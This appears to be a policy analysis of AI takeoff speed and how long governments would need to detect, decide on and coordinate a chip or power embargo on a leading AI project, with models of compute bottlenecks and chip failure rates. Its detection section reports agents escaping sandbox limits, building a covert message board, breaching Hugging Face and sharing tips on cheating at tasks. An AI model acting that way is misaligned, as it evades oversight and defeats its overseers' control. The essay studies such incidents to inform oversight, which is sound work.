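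Other forecasters give lower probabilities. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a late November podcast debate between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave a probability of more than 50% that AI will surpass any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that even the lower probability calls for a serious plan.

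### How much progress could fit into a year?

METR measured a company where people still direct the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models a company that has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays fixed. It estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would then fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

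Three parameters produce most of this result:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over. Forethought's range is 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research are the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if this is above 1. The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limit is how far software can improve before no further gains are possible. The range is 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

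Estimating the second parameter involves a lot of guesswork. Forethought starts from the image-recognition estimate of 1.4. It doubles that to 2.8 because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper, then raises it to 4 to account for improvements made after the initial training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger machines to develop new methods for, and to 1.2 because the easiest ideas will have been found by 2030. Each adjustment is larger than the 0.2 gap between the median and a fizzle.

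At the median values, the shrink factor starts at about 0.97, much closer to 1 than the 0.8 of the standard example, and it rises above 1 after about seven doublings as software approaches its limit. Most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every 3 months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to 11 days. Ten software doublings would then take about 3.4 months, compared with 3.75 months with the same jump and no further acceleration.

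A sudden jump is worse for outsiders than gradual acceleration, because they would not see doubling times shorten beforehand. Forethought concedes that the jump might be smaller in practice, since weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements. METR's results suggest that AI systems have begun to find them. Forethought also ran a version with gradual automation, and its broad conclusions held. It describes the analysis as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers.

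### Can AI labour replace computing power?

The main objection to these forecasts is that computing power limits AI research, because researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips will mostly be waiting for results. As the easy ideas run out, each new one takes more experiments, so progress slows.

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If research depends equally on computing power and labour, and both start at 1, the function is:

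pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is negative, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with compute fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ), however many researchers there are or however fast they think. If ρ is 0, the function takes the Cobb–Douglas form, in which the pace grows with the square root of labour and has no ceiling.

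Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out the ceiling for several values of ρ. The same formula gives the pace for any amount of labour:

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimates from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has used an estimate of about −0.4 for American manufacturing to argue that limited compute could stop a software explosion early.

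Forethought doubts that figures from factories apply, because they come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also reflect the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers cleverer or faster. More efficient AI also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips can't. Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case the bottleneck would matter only late in the explosion. Even so, it gives only a 10–40% chance that effective compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

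METR's finding rules out less than it might seem to. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much help researchers must be getting if the overall pace of progress has doubled. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Training compute also drives progress, so software has to improve about two to three times as fast for the total to double. Under Cobb–Douglas, labour must then rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

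A software speed-up of two to three is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 2 but consistent with every other row of the table. The speed-ups in those other rows differ by less than a third with ten times the labour, but more than sixfold with a thousand times the labour. A project could therefore speed up as the optimists predict and still reach a hard limit soon afterwards.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure the parameter ρ directly in AI companies. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The paper reports the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, compute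 eventually becomes a hard limit.

The first version of the estimate measures compute as raw computing power and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. The second measures it as the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Those models have grown so fast that such experiments have become more expensive even relative to wages, and the estimate falls to −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

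In the first case, an explosion requires only that the workforce grow faster than ideas get harder to find. In the second, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The second version fits Whitfill and Wu's data more closely, but it has a serious weakness because they assumed that the number of large experiments never changed, which is one of the things they needed to measure. The assumption came from taking one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024 and applying that ratio to every company and year. Forethought gives another reason to doubt that large experiments are essential: the number that the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress.

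*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a newer test, measures the trade-off in AI systems themselves. Models designed experiments for eight research problems, and a separate coding system carried them out. The score is how much less compute a model needs than the best human expert to reach the same result. The expert would need 2.3 times as much compute to match Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

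So better judgement can replace some computing power, at least in small experiments. But Sherburn found no such acceleration in the quality of the final results, which still doubles about every 15 months for leading models. Even within one set of tests, whether progress has sped up depends on which quantity the analyst measures.

If labour can't replace compute, AI capability will grow more slowly, and outsiders will do more damage by withholding chips.

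### The judgement that nobody can score

TasteVal gives the AI model a problem and a score to improve, but much of research is deciding which problems are worth solving and which scores are worth improving. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a model around this difference, starting from the AI Futures Project's model.

In Bodkin's model, researchers first run small experiments, where good judgement produces better candidates. They then try the best candidate at full scale, where only part of the gain survives. Bodkin calls the surviving share "transfer". That gain must also correspond to something people want, such as a more capable or inventive system, and he calls this match "validity". AI can practise transfer, because a large run soon shows whether a small result held up. Validity is much harder to practise, since systems can learn to game a measure and the real test may come only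 when people use the product.

The AI Futures Project assumes that research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin uses the same rate for transfer, but his baseline assumes that validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations. With that baseline, his model predicts a TED-AI in February 2029. If validity also improves by 3 standard deviations, the date is June 2027. Changing this one assumption, about a skill that nobody has measured, moves the forecast by 20 months, longer than some of the response times considered so far.

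The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises a more general version of this doubt. He argues that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither necessarily speeds up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet release products only moderately faster. He expects people to remain the bottleneck for work that is hard to specify. He also notes that real progress, unlike productivity, often becomes clear only in retrospect.

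METR's report weakens part of this argument because it found faster progress, not just more automated tasks. But it found this faster progress on well-specified tasks, where Bodkin and Narayanan would most expect it. The later date therefore remains quite possible, though a careful outsider would plan for the earlier one.

### Three ways leverage can expire

Outside leverage could outlast the arrival of an SAR or a TED-AI, because such a system might still run on chips that outsiders supply, in buildings that a government could disconnect from the grid. A forecast of when the system will arrive is therefore not enough to predict when leverage will expire. Leverage could expire in three ways.

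The project, or the state behind it, could gain a decisive military or strategic advantage. It might then still need foreign chips, but it could force others to deliver them.

The project could also learn to evade a cutoff, for example by buying through intermediaries, hiding chips or doing more with the ones it has. If its software becomes twice as efficient, half as many chips can do the same work, so it needs to smuggle or conceal fewer. After ten such doublings, it could repeat its original work on about a thousandth of the chips. Lifland and colleagues also expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for an SAR built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. If it did, outsiders who cut off only the original developer would leave China's project running.

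Finally, the project could become independent by making its own chips, machines and electricity. This would probably take longest, because the chip industry relies on equipment that took decades to develop. Independence would end the threat of an embargo, but a stronger state could still seize or bomb the factories.

The window closes at whichever comes first. Suppose that evasion takes six doublings, superiority ten and the know-how for independence twenty. With constant 6-month doublings, these arrive after 36, 60 and 120 months, so the deadline depends heavily on which of them outsiders worry about. In the standard example, they arrive after 22, 27 and 30 months. When growth accelerates that quickly, the different forms of leverage expire within months of each other, and only the time needed to build things can separate them further.

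### Why a constant lead grows

Superiority depends on both the leader's capability and its lead over rivals. In his case for a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff, Kokotajlo argues that if a rival stays the same number of months behind while progress speeds up, it falls further behind in capability.

A rival that follows the same growth path as the leader, exactly 6 months later, can still fall further behind in capability. If capability doubled every 6 months, the leader would always be twice as capable as the rival. In the standard example, where each doubling takes less time than the last, the leader is twice as capable at month 6, 3.5 times at month 18 and 8.6 times at month 24. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, shortly before month 27, it is 26 times as capable.

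The weak point is the assumption that the lag stays constant. Rivals can copy published ideas, hire staff or steal models, and their own AI systems may help them do so faster. If the lag shrank in proportion to the doubling time, the leader's advantage would stay twofold. The lag is more likely to persist where catching up depends on building data centres or obtaining scarce chips, since these don't speed up just because the leader's research does.

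Outsiders should consider timing when they count their allies, because a coalition that could outweigh the leader at month 12 may not be able to at month 24, even if every member kept up its own programme.

### From the laboratory to the world

A project that leads in AI research may still have to design and test weapons, build factories, and train people or machines to use the results before its lead gives it military power. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra suggests judging takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level systems soon but think these systems will take a long time to transform the physical world.

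Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that companies may automate much of their own research, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument is about jobs, but it partly applies to armies, which also have to adopt a technology before it helps them.

Construction time could lengthen the window. If superiority needed ten doublings and then a year of building, the window in the standard example would be 39 months instead of 27. A fixed delay matters most when growth is fast, because the doublings then take little time. It would help outside powers much less against a project that could gain superiority through software alone, for instance by disabling other countries' networks.

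The extra time also helps only if outsiders can still use it. Mowshowitz distinguishes three dates: when an AI system gains a capability, when it changes the physical world, and when human decisions stop affecting the outcome. The last of these, the point of no return, could come before most of the physical effects. Outsiders might be unable to cut off a project that had already secured its chips and power, even if its factories were still half built.

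### How many doublings?

The number of doublings needed to end outside leverage is unknown, and it isn't clear which quantity to measure. The number could be different for money, the number of AI researchers, effective compute and military strength.

Effective compute can at least be compared with past progress. Forethought estimates that it has recently grown about tenfold a year, so ten doublings correspond to three years of progress, the time between GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, and ChatGPT. Twenty doublings are a millionfold increase, or six years of progress. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that this might turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million that are far more capable and think four times as fast. That sounds much more like a decisive advantage than the step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, but nobody has shown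 where between ten and twenty doublings the threshold lies, or whether it lies beyond twenty.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether growth is steady or accelerating. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so twice that pace would be a doubling every 1.8 months. If that pace held steady, ten doublings would take 18 months and twenty would take 36. If each doubling instead took 0.8 times as long as the one before, the first ten would take 8 months and the next ten would take less than one month.

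## How long do outsiders take to detect, decide and coordinate?

In the standard example, outsiders have just under 27 months in all, and they need part of that for the project to run through its stocks. A few dated cases suggest how long people take before that stage begins. None involves an AI project close to a decisive advantage, and the length of each depends heavily on which dates count as its start and end.

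### Detection

In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training environments, agents (AI systems carrying out tasks on their own) had no internet access and no way to contact each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got around both limits. On 12 May, one agent left a note in an internal software store called Artifactory, asking the others for a missing file. Agents turned the store into a message board, where they shared ways of reaching the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

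| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first note |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the board | About 15 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue | 46 |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident | 54 |
| 19 July | A second alert starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity | 68 |
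| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 70 |

The June alert was a near miss. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board. Their repairs wiped it by accident, and agents had built another by 8 July.

Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* says that OpenAI trained models for months with access to the board and detected it only after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline roughly supports that length, putting it at about ten weeks, but some of its staff had seen the board within three weeks. Most of the delay came between seeing the board and understanding what it meant.

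Outsiders took longer in a related case, even though the evidence was on a public website. According to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, agents with names like "OpenAIResearcher" made more than 15,000 edits from late May to a German-language wiki for programmers, where they swapped tips on cheating at their tasks. Outside researchers published their findings on 4 September, more than three months after the edits began. OpenAI reportedly learned of the edits a few weeks before publication. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no date in its public statement, in which it argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

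Reporting laws will help only with part of this. New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but that period starts only once the developer has recognised one, and OpenAI's leaders took 68 days to do that. Definitions of an incident also vary. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a 2026 federal draft would count some incidents that had not yet harmed anyone but, unlike state laws, would leave out models that deceive their developers to escape control. None of these definitions covers faster capability growth.

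Outsiders in the race need to notice faster growth, which leaves no single trace like a note in a software store. The best example is METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The faster period began around October 2025, and METR published its finding about 13 months later, on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff arrived only on 12 August, so about ten of those months passed before the assessment began, and the assessment itself took less than three.

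Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks before he wrote, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. That earlier evidence would shorten the delay to about a year. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the better-informed outsiders, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

It can be hard to tell at the time whether models have crossed even a company's own warning thresholds. In August, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR reached this judgement 16 weeks after 15 July, having seen a private version of the report.

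Two months is a reasonable fast value for detection, because that is about how long OpenAI took to uncover a dangerous pattern on its own servers. The slow value is thirteen months, though detection could easily take longer if a project refused to let evaluators in. For the middle value, suppose evaluators already have access and, three months after growth speeds up, begin an assessment like METR's. They would report after about six months.

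### Decision

Governments can decide within days. Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada promised to cut selected Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network banks use for payment messages, and to stop Russia's central bank from using its foreign reserves. American and European bans on dealing with the central bank took effect on 28 February, four days after the invasion. Seven banks lost access to SWIFT on 12 March, 16 days after the invasion.

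The four days count only from the invasion. The decision took 11 weeks if counted from 12 December 2021, when the G7 countries publicly threatened severe sanctions. The US Treasury acted under an executive order from April 2021, and the EU amended sanctions rules it had written in 2014. Having legal authority in advance can shorten the decision stage. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the US government could already make AI companies slow down with little setup time.

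Legislation is much slower, even when drafting goes well. On 4 June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By early December, after six months and a revision, it was still not law.

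A second bill, the SAFE AI Act, shows how much time can pass after the vote. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress had passed it that day, those measures would have started in June 2028, more than 22 months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

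New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, has gone further:

- A member of the state assembly introduced it in March 2025.
- The legislature passed it in June 2025.
- The governor signed it in December 2025, about nine months after its introduction.
- It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction.

It might not have survived that long. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warned in June that the federal draft could override several state laws of this kind. That is now less likely, because none of the three main federal bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would override stronger state laws.

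The executive branch has been quicker. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, a deadline that was less than four weeks away when Hashim and colleagues reported it. They also write that one federal bill, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

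The four-part response lag has no separate entry for the wait between signing a law and applying it, so the decision stage includes that wait. A fast decision takes four days, or 0.1 months, if the authority and plans already exist. A middle one takes nine months, the time from the RAISE Act's introduction to its signature, if the rules apply at once. A slow one takes 22 months. The last two figures are probably too low because they start with a written bill and leave out the time taken to decide to write one.

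### Coordination

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department published rules restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Japanese and Dutch companies also make such equipment, so the United States needed both governments to adopt similar rules.

| Date | Step | Months since the US rules |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2023 | The three governments reportedly reach an agreement | 3.7 |
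| 8 March 2023 | The Dutch government tells parliament about its plan | 5.0 |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan's rules take effect | 9.5 |
| 1 September 2023 | The Dutch rules take effect | 10.8 |
| 1 January 2024 | The Dutch company ASML's licences to keep shipping newly restricted machines to China have run out | 14.8 |

Agreement took less than four months, and turning it into rules took another six or seven. The table may understate how long the negotiations took, because Bloomberg reported in July 2022 that American officials were pressing the Dutch to restrict sales. Counting from then, the Dutch rules took about 14 months. This was the pace of a small group of friendly governments with only a handful of companies to regulate.

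The sanctions on Russia came far more quickly. All 27 EU member states had to agree, and they did so within days. Japan joined the SWIFT measures on 27 February, and Switzerland said on 28 February that it would adopt the EU's sanctions.

Treaties are at the other extreme. The United States put forward a draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1965, and the treaty entered into force four and a half years later, in March 1970. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks federal laws would be better than industry coordination, and treaties better still, but that both might take years and there may not be enough time. For the same reason, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond favours an agreement among American AI companies under the Defense Production Act, with a narrow antitrust exemption. That would involve only one government, but it would do nothing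 about China.

Coordination time also depends on which countries have to join first. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and in perhaps a couple of years if China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. On those figures, China's agreement is urgent, and most other countries could join later. Scher and colleagues also want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly.

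Reasonable values for how long a few suppliers would take to impose an embargo are 0.1 months (fast), 10 months (middle) and 15 months (slow). The middle value is how long it took in the chip case for the Japanese and Dutch rules to start, and the slow value is how long it took for ASML's licences to expire. A treaty would take longer than 15 months.

### Adding up the ranges

| Months | Fast | Middle | Slow |
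|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Decision | 0.1 | 9 | 22 |
| Coordination | 0.1 | 10 | 15 |
| Total, one stage after another | 2.2 | 25 | 50 |
| Total, if decision and coordination overlap completely | 2.1 | 16 | 35 |

These figures are judgements based on a handful of cases, and the fast column describes governments that had prepared. With constant 6-month doublings, even the slow total of 50 months would leave ten months of the 60-month window for the project's supplies to run down. In the standard example, the middle total leaves less than two months, or almost 11 if governments negotiate while they decide. By month 25, the project would have completed eight of its ten doublings.

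The middle and slow totals may count some time twice, because the ten months Japan and the Netherlands took include their own domestic decisions. For a similar coalition, the true middle total is therefore probably between 16 and 25 months.

### Cases that never finished

A response delay can be recorded only if somebody eventually acted. An average of recorded delays is therefore too short, because it leaves out the cases where nobody did.

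Suppose ten alarms go off. Governments act on four of them, after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and still haven't acted on the other six after three years. The four recorded delays average 7.5 months, but the median delay for all ten alarms is more than 36 months. A race model that used 7.5 months would account only for the alarms that governments acted on.

American AI law has many such unfinished cases. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some may still pass, and their delays will then be longer than any that could have been measured from finished laws in September.

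Measured delays can also be too short if they leave out earlier failed attempts. California's SB 53, another law on frontier developers, took effect on 1 January 2026, about a year after a state senator introduced it. The same senator had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. The delay was almost 23 months if counted from the introduction of SB 1047.

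Recorded detection delays could be biased in either direction. They leave out incidents that were never found, which makes them too short. But incidents that staff catch within an hour rarely make the news, so the famous cases may be unusually slow. There is no similar reason to think the recorded delays for decision and coordination are too long, and the table's middle values for those two stages should probably be higher.

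### Would an emergency speed things up?

Governments might act much faster if they could see an emergency, and the Russian sanctions are good evidence of this. OpenAI also moved fast once it understood the problem. It began stopping the evaluations on the day of the second alert, discovered the agents' connection to the Hugging Face attack the next day and told the public the day after that.

But before those two days, the company had gone 68 days without grasping what was happening. An emergency speeds up only the stages that come after somebody recognises it. The invasion was impossible to miss because it happened on a specific date in a specific place, and American officials had been predicting it for months. A project whose doublings are getting shorter may produce no event that obvious until late in its growth.

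Sanctions can also take longer when they would hurt the countries imposing them. Europe needed Russian oil, and in the same emergency the EU took until 3 June 2022 to agree to ban most seaborne imports of Russian crude. The ban took effect on 5 December, more than nine months after the invasion. An embargo on a leading AI project would also hurt the countries imposing it, since their companies would lose a very large customer and their economies might lose the project's services. The oil ban is therefore a better guide than the banking sanctions to how long such an embargo would take, unless the danger looks so great that governments disregard the economic harm to themselves.

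The Hugging Face attack was a kind of visible emergency, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the world. Four and a half months after the disclosure, Congress had serious bills but had passed no law, while the White House was already setting deadlines. An emergency would therefore probably bring some action within weeks, but mostly under powers officials already had.

Even an immediate reaction would not make up for slow detection. If detection takes 13 months and an emergency cuts decision and coordination to four days each, the response still takes more than 13 months. In the standard example, that leaves half the window. But if the first doubling takes three months instead of six, as it would at the doubled pace METR measured, the window is 13.4 months, which leaves about four days for the embargo to take effect.

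## How long after supplies stop does a project feel the shortage?

A chip embargo stops the flow of new chips, but the stock already installed keeps working, so at first the project loses only its planned growth. A power cutoff acts within hours or days unless there is generation on site, because a data centre uses electricity as soon as it arrives.

New chips are easier to track than chips already sold, as *The Closing Window* (2026) also argues, so an embargo on new chips is the easiest to enforce, but it takes effect slowly.

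### A worked example

If C0 is the number of chips when deliveries stop and a is the share that fails each year, the number left after t years is:

C(t) = C0 × (1 − a)^t

If 9% of a project's chips fail each year after supplies stop, the project still has 91% of them after one year and 83% after two. The shortage is larger relative to the project's planned growth. The takeoff model by ronbodkin follows the AI Futures Project in assuming that computing power multiplies by about 2.8 each year. If the project had planned for that growth, it would have 57% of the compute it expected after 6 months and 33% (0.91/2.8) after 12.

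The shortage grows gradually, so the depletion lag depends on how large a shortfall counts as a constraint. In this example, the project is 10% short of its plan after about one month, 25% after three months and 50% after 7.4 months.

How soon the project feels the shortage depends much more on its planned growth rate than on chip failures. Even if no chip ever failed, the project would have only 36% of its planned compute after a year. Estimates of the growth rate vary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. An older Epoch AI analysis based on spending put OpenAI's growth at 2.2-fold a year.

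| Planned growth per year | Share of plan after 6 months | Share of plan after 12 months | Growth rate of effective compute, as a share of the planned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 64% | 41% | 66% |
| 2.8-fold | 57% | 33% | 60% |
| 4-fold | 48% | 23% | 53% |

The last column includes software gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that AI software becomes about six times as efficient each year. Under the 2.8-fold plan, effective compute would have grown 2.8 × 6 = 17-fold in a year. After the cutoff, it still grows 0.91 × 6 = 5.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 60% of the earlier rate, and the doubling time lengthens from 2.9 months to 4.9. Chip failures would cancel out the software gains only if five of every six chips broke each year.

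This is too favorable to the project, because it assumes that software improves just as fast with fewer chips for experiments. The slowdown is probably less than proportional to the cut in chips. Parrack (2026) guesses in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast.

### How often do chips fail?

The 9% figure is based on *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training one of its language models. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty chips caused 148 of them and the chips' memory another 72. That is about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips, which news reports such as one by SpaceDaily presented as an annual failure rate of 9%.

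Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, objects that Meta counted job interruptions, not dead chips. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip most AI runs on.) After most memory errors, the chip switches to a spare row of memory and works again once restarted. One faulty machine can also stop a job many times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later job on about 32,000 GPUs in which engineers traced 37 interruptions to seven servers. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 in Meta's 2024 figures at eight GPUs per server, so large jobs may now be interrupted less often.

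The failures that matter in an embargo are those that force a project to discard a chip. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports errors and replacements on Delta, an American academic supercomputer. Delta's 448 A100s, the generation before the H100, produced 14,821 critical errors in 895 days, but operators replaced only four of the chips. They replaced two of its 608 H100s in 146 days. These counts imply yearly losses of about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s.

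Two replacements are a small sample, consistent with a true H100 replacement rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's chips were also busy only about half the time, and a leading AI company would work them harder. Zeoli responds with data from a larger machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran 27,756 older Nvidia chips at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of those chips ever had a double-bit memory error, though chips can fail in other ways too.

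At the high end, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of chips are lost each year. It bases this on Titan, another Oak Ridge supercomputer, whose GPUs it says lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Goedecke reads the data from the same machine very differently in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. Titan blew cold air upwards through stacked cages, and in the bottom cage, which got the coldest air, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. If 30% had failed each year, only about a third would have survived that long. The GATE figure therefore seems too high for chips with good cooling, though it may be realistic for chips without it.

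| Basis for the yearly loss | Loss per year | Chips left after 2 years | Share of planned compute after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 replacements at Delta | 0.4% | 99% | 36% |
| H100 replacements at Delta | 0.8% | 98% | 35% |
| GPU-related interruptions at Meta | 9% | 83% | 33% |
| GATE's assumption | 30% | 49% | 25% |

Nine per cent is probably several times too high as a rate of permanent loss, so the worked example likely overstates the embargo's effect. The error hardly changes the shortfall in the first year, but it matters more if outsiders are hoping that the stock will wear out.

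### How long do chips last?

Some commentators expect this. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a useful life of one to three years, a figure that is often repeated but thinly supported. It cites an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced what is evidently the same quotation to a social media post by an anonymous investor, who seems to have taken it from a paid interview.

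There is more evidence on the other side, but most of it is companies' own statements. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. Zeoli notes that cloud companies withdrew three older Nvidia models after seven to nine years, and never because the chips had stopped working. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, in his letter to shareholders, put the useful life of the company's chips, servers and networking gear at five to six years.

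Much of this dispute is about when it makes financial sense to replace chips, and an embargo changes that. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a site with limited power may retire working chips because newer ones do more computation per kilowatt. A project that can't get newer chips would have no reason to do this and would keep its old ones until they broke, so the chip lifetimes in company accounts understate how long it could keep running.

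A fast-growing project's chips are also mostly new. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI added more than three quarters of its end-2025 computing power during 2025. Even if chips wore out after three years, most of that stock would outlast the standard example's window of just under 27 months.

### What lengthens the lag

Deliveries may not stop on the day of the announcement. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a delay between Nvidia recording a sale and OpenAI being able to use the chips, so some chips will already be on their way. There seems to be no good public figure for how many chips are in transit or how many AI companies keep in storage. If the project goes on receiving chips as planned for another six months, it falls to half its planned compute after 13.4 months instead of 7.4.

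A larger reserve is the computing power that AI companies use to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between customers and research in 2025. If such a company shut down its products and gave every chip to research, its research compute would immediately double. In the worked example, research compute would then stay above the planned level for 7.4 months after deliveries stopped, and would not fall to half that level until almost month 15. The company would probably move only some of its chips, because it needs revenue from its products to pay rent and staff, but a state that had taken over the project might not care about losing that revenue.

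The project could also rent chips that other people already own, or get used ones. Google Cloud lets customers reserve GPUs between six hours and three days ahead, but cloud companies usually offer only hundreds or low thousands this way, far fewer than a leading project uses. Fortune (2025) reported on a note from Yardeni Research about linking idle chips in homes, offices, universities and cryptocurrency-mining servers. Such networks can be slower than a single data centre and would suit separate small experiments better than one large training run, in which all the chips must stay synchronised.

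These reserves determine whether an embargo works at all in the standard example. With the middle values for detection, decision and coordination, outsiders have less than two months left when supplies stop, or almost 11 months if governments negotiate while they decide. The embargo takes 7.4 months to halve the project's planned compute, which is soon enough only if governments negotiate while they decide. If orders keep arriving for six months, or if the project turns all its chips over to research, the halving comes too late in both cases.

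### What shortens the lag

Chips need spare parts, maintenance, software updates and cooling, and outsiders could withhold some of these too.

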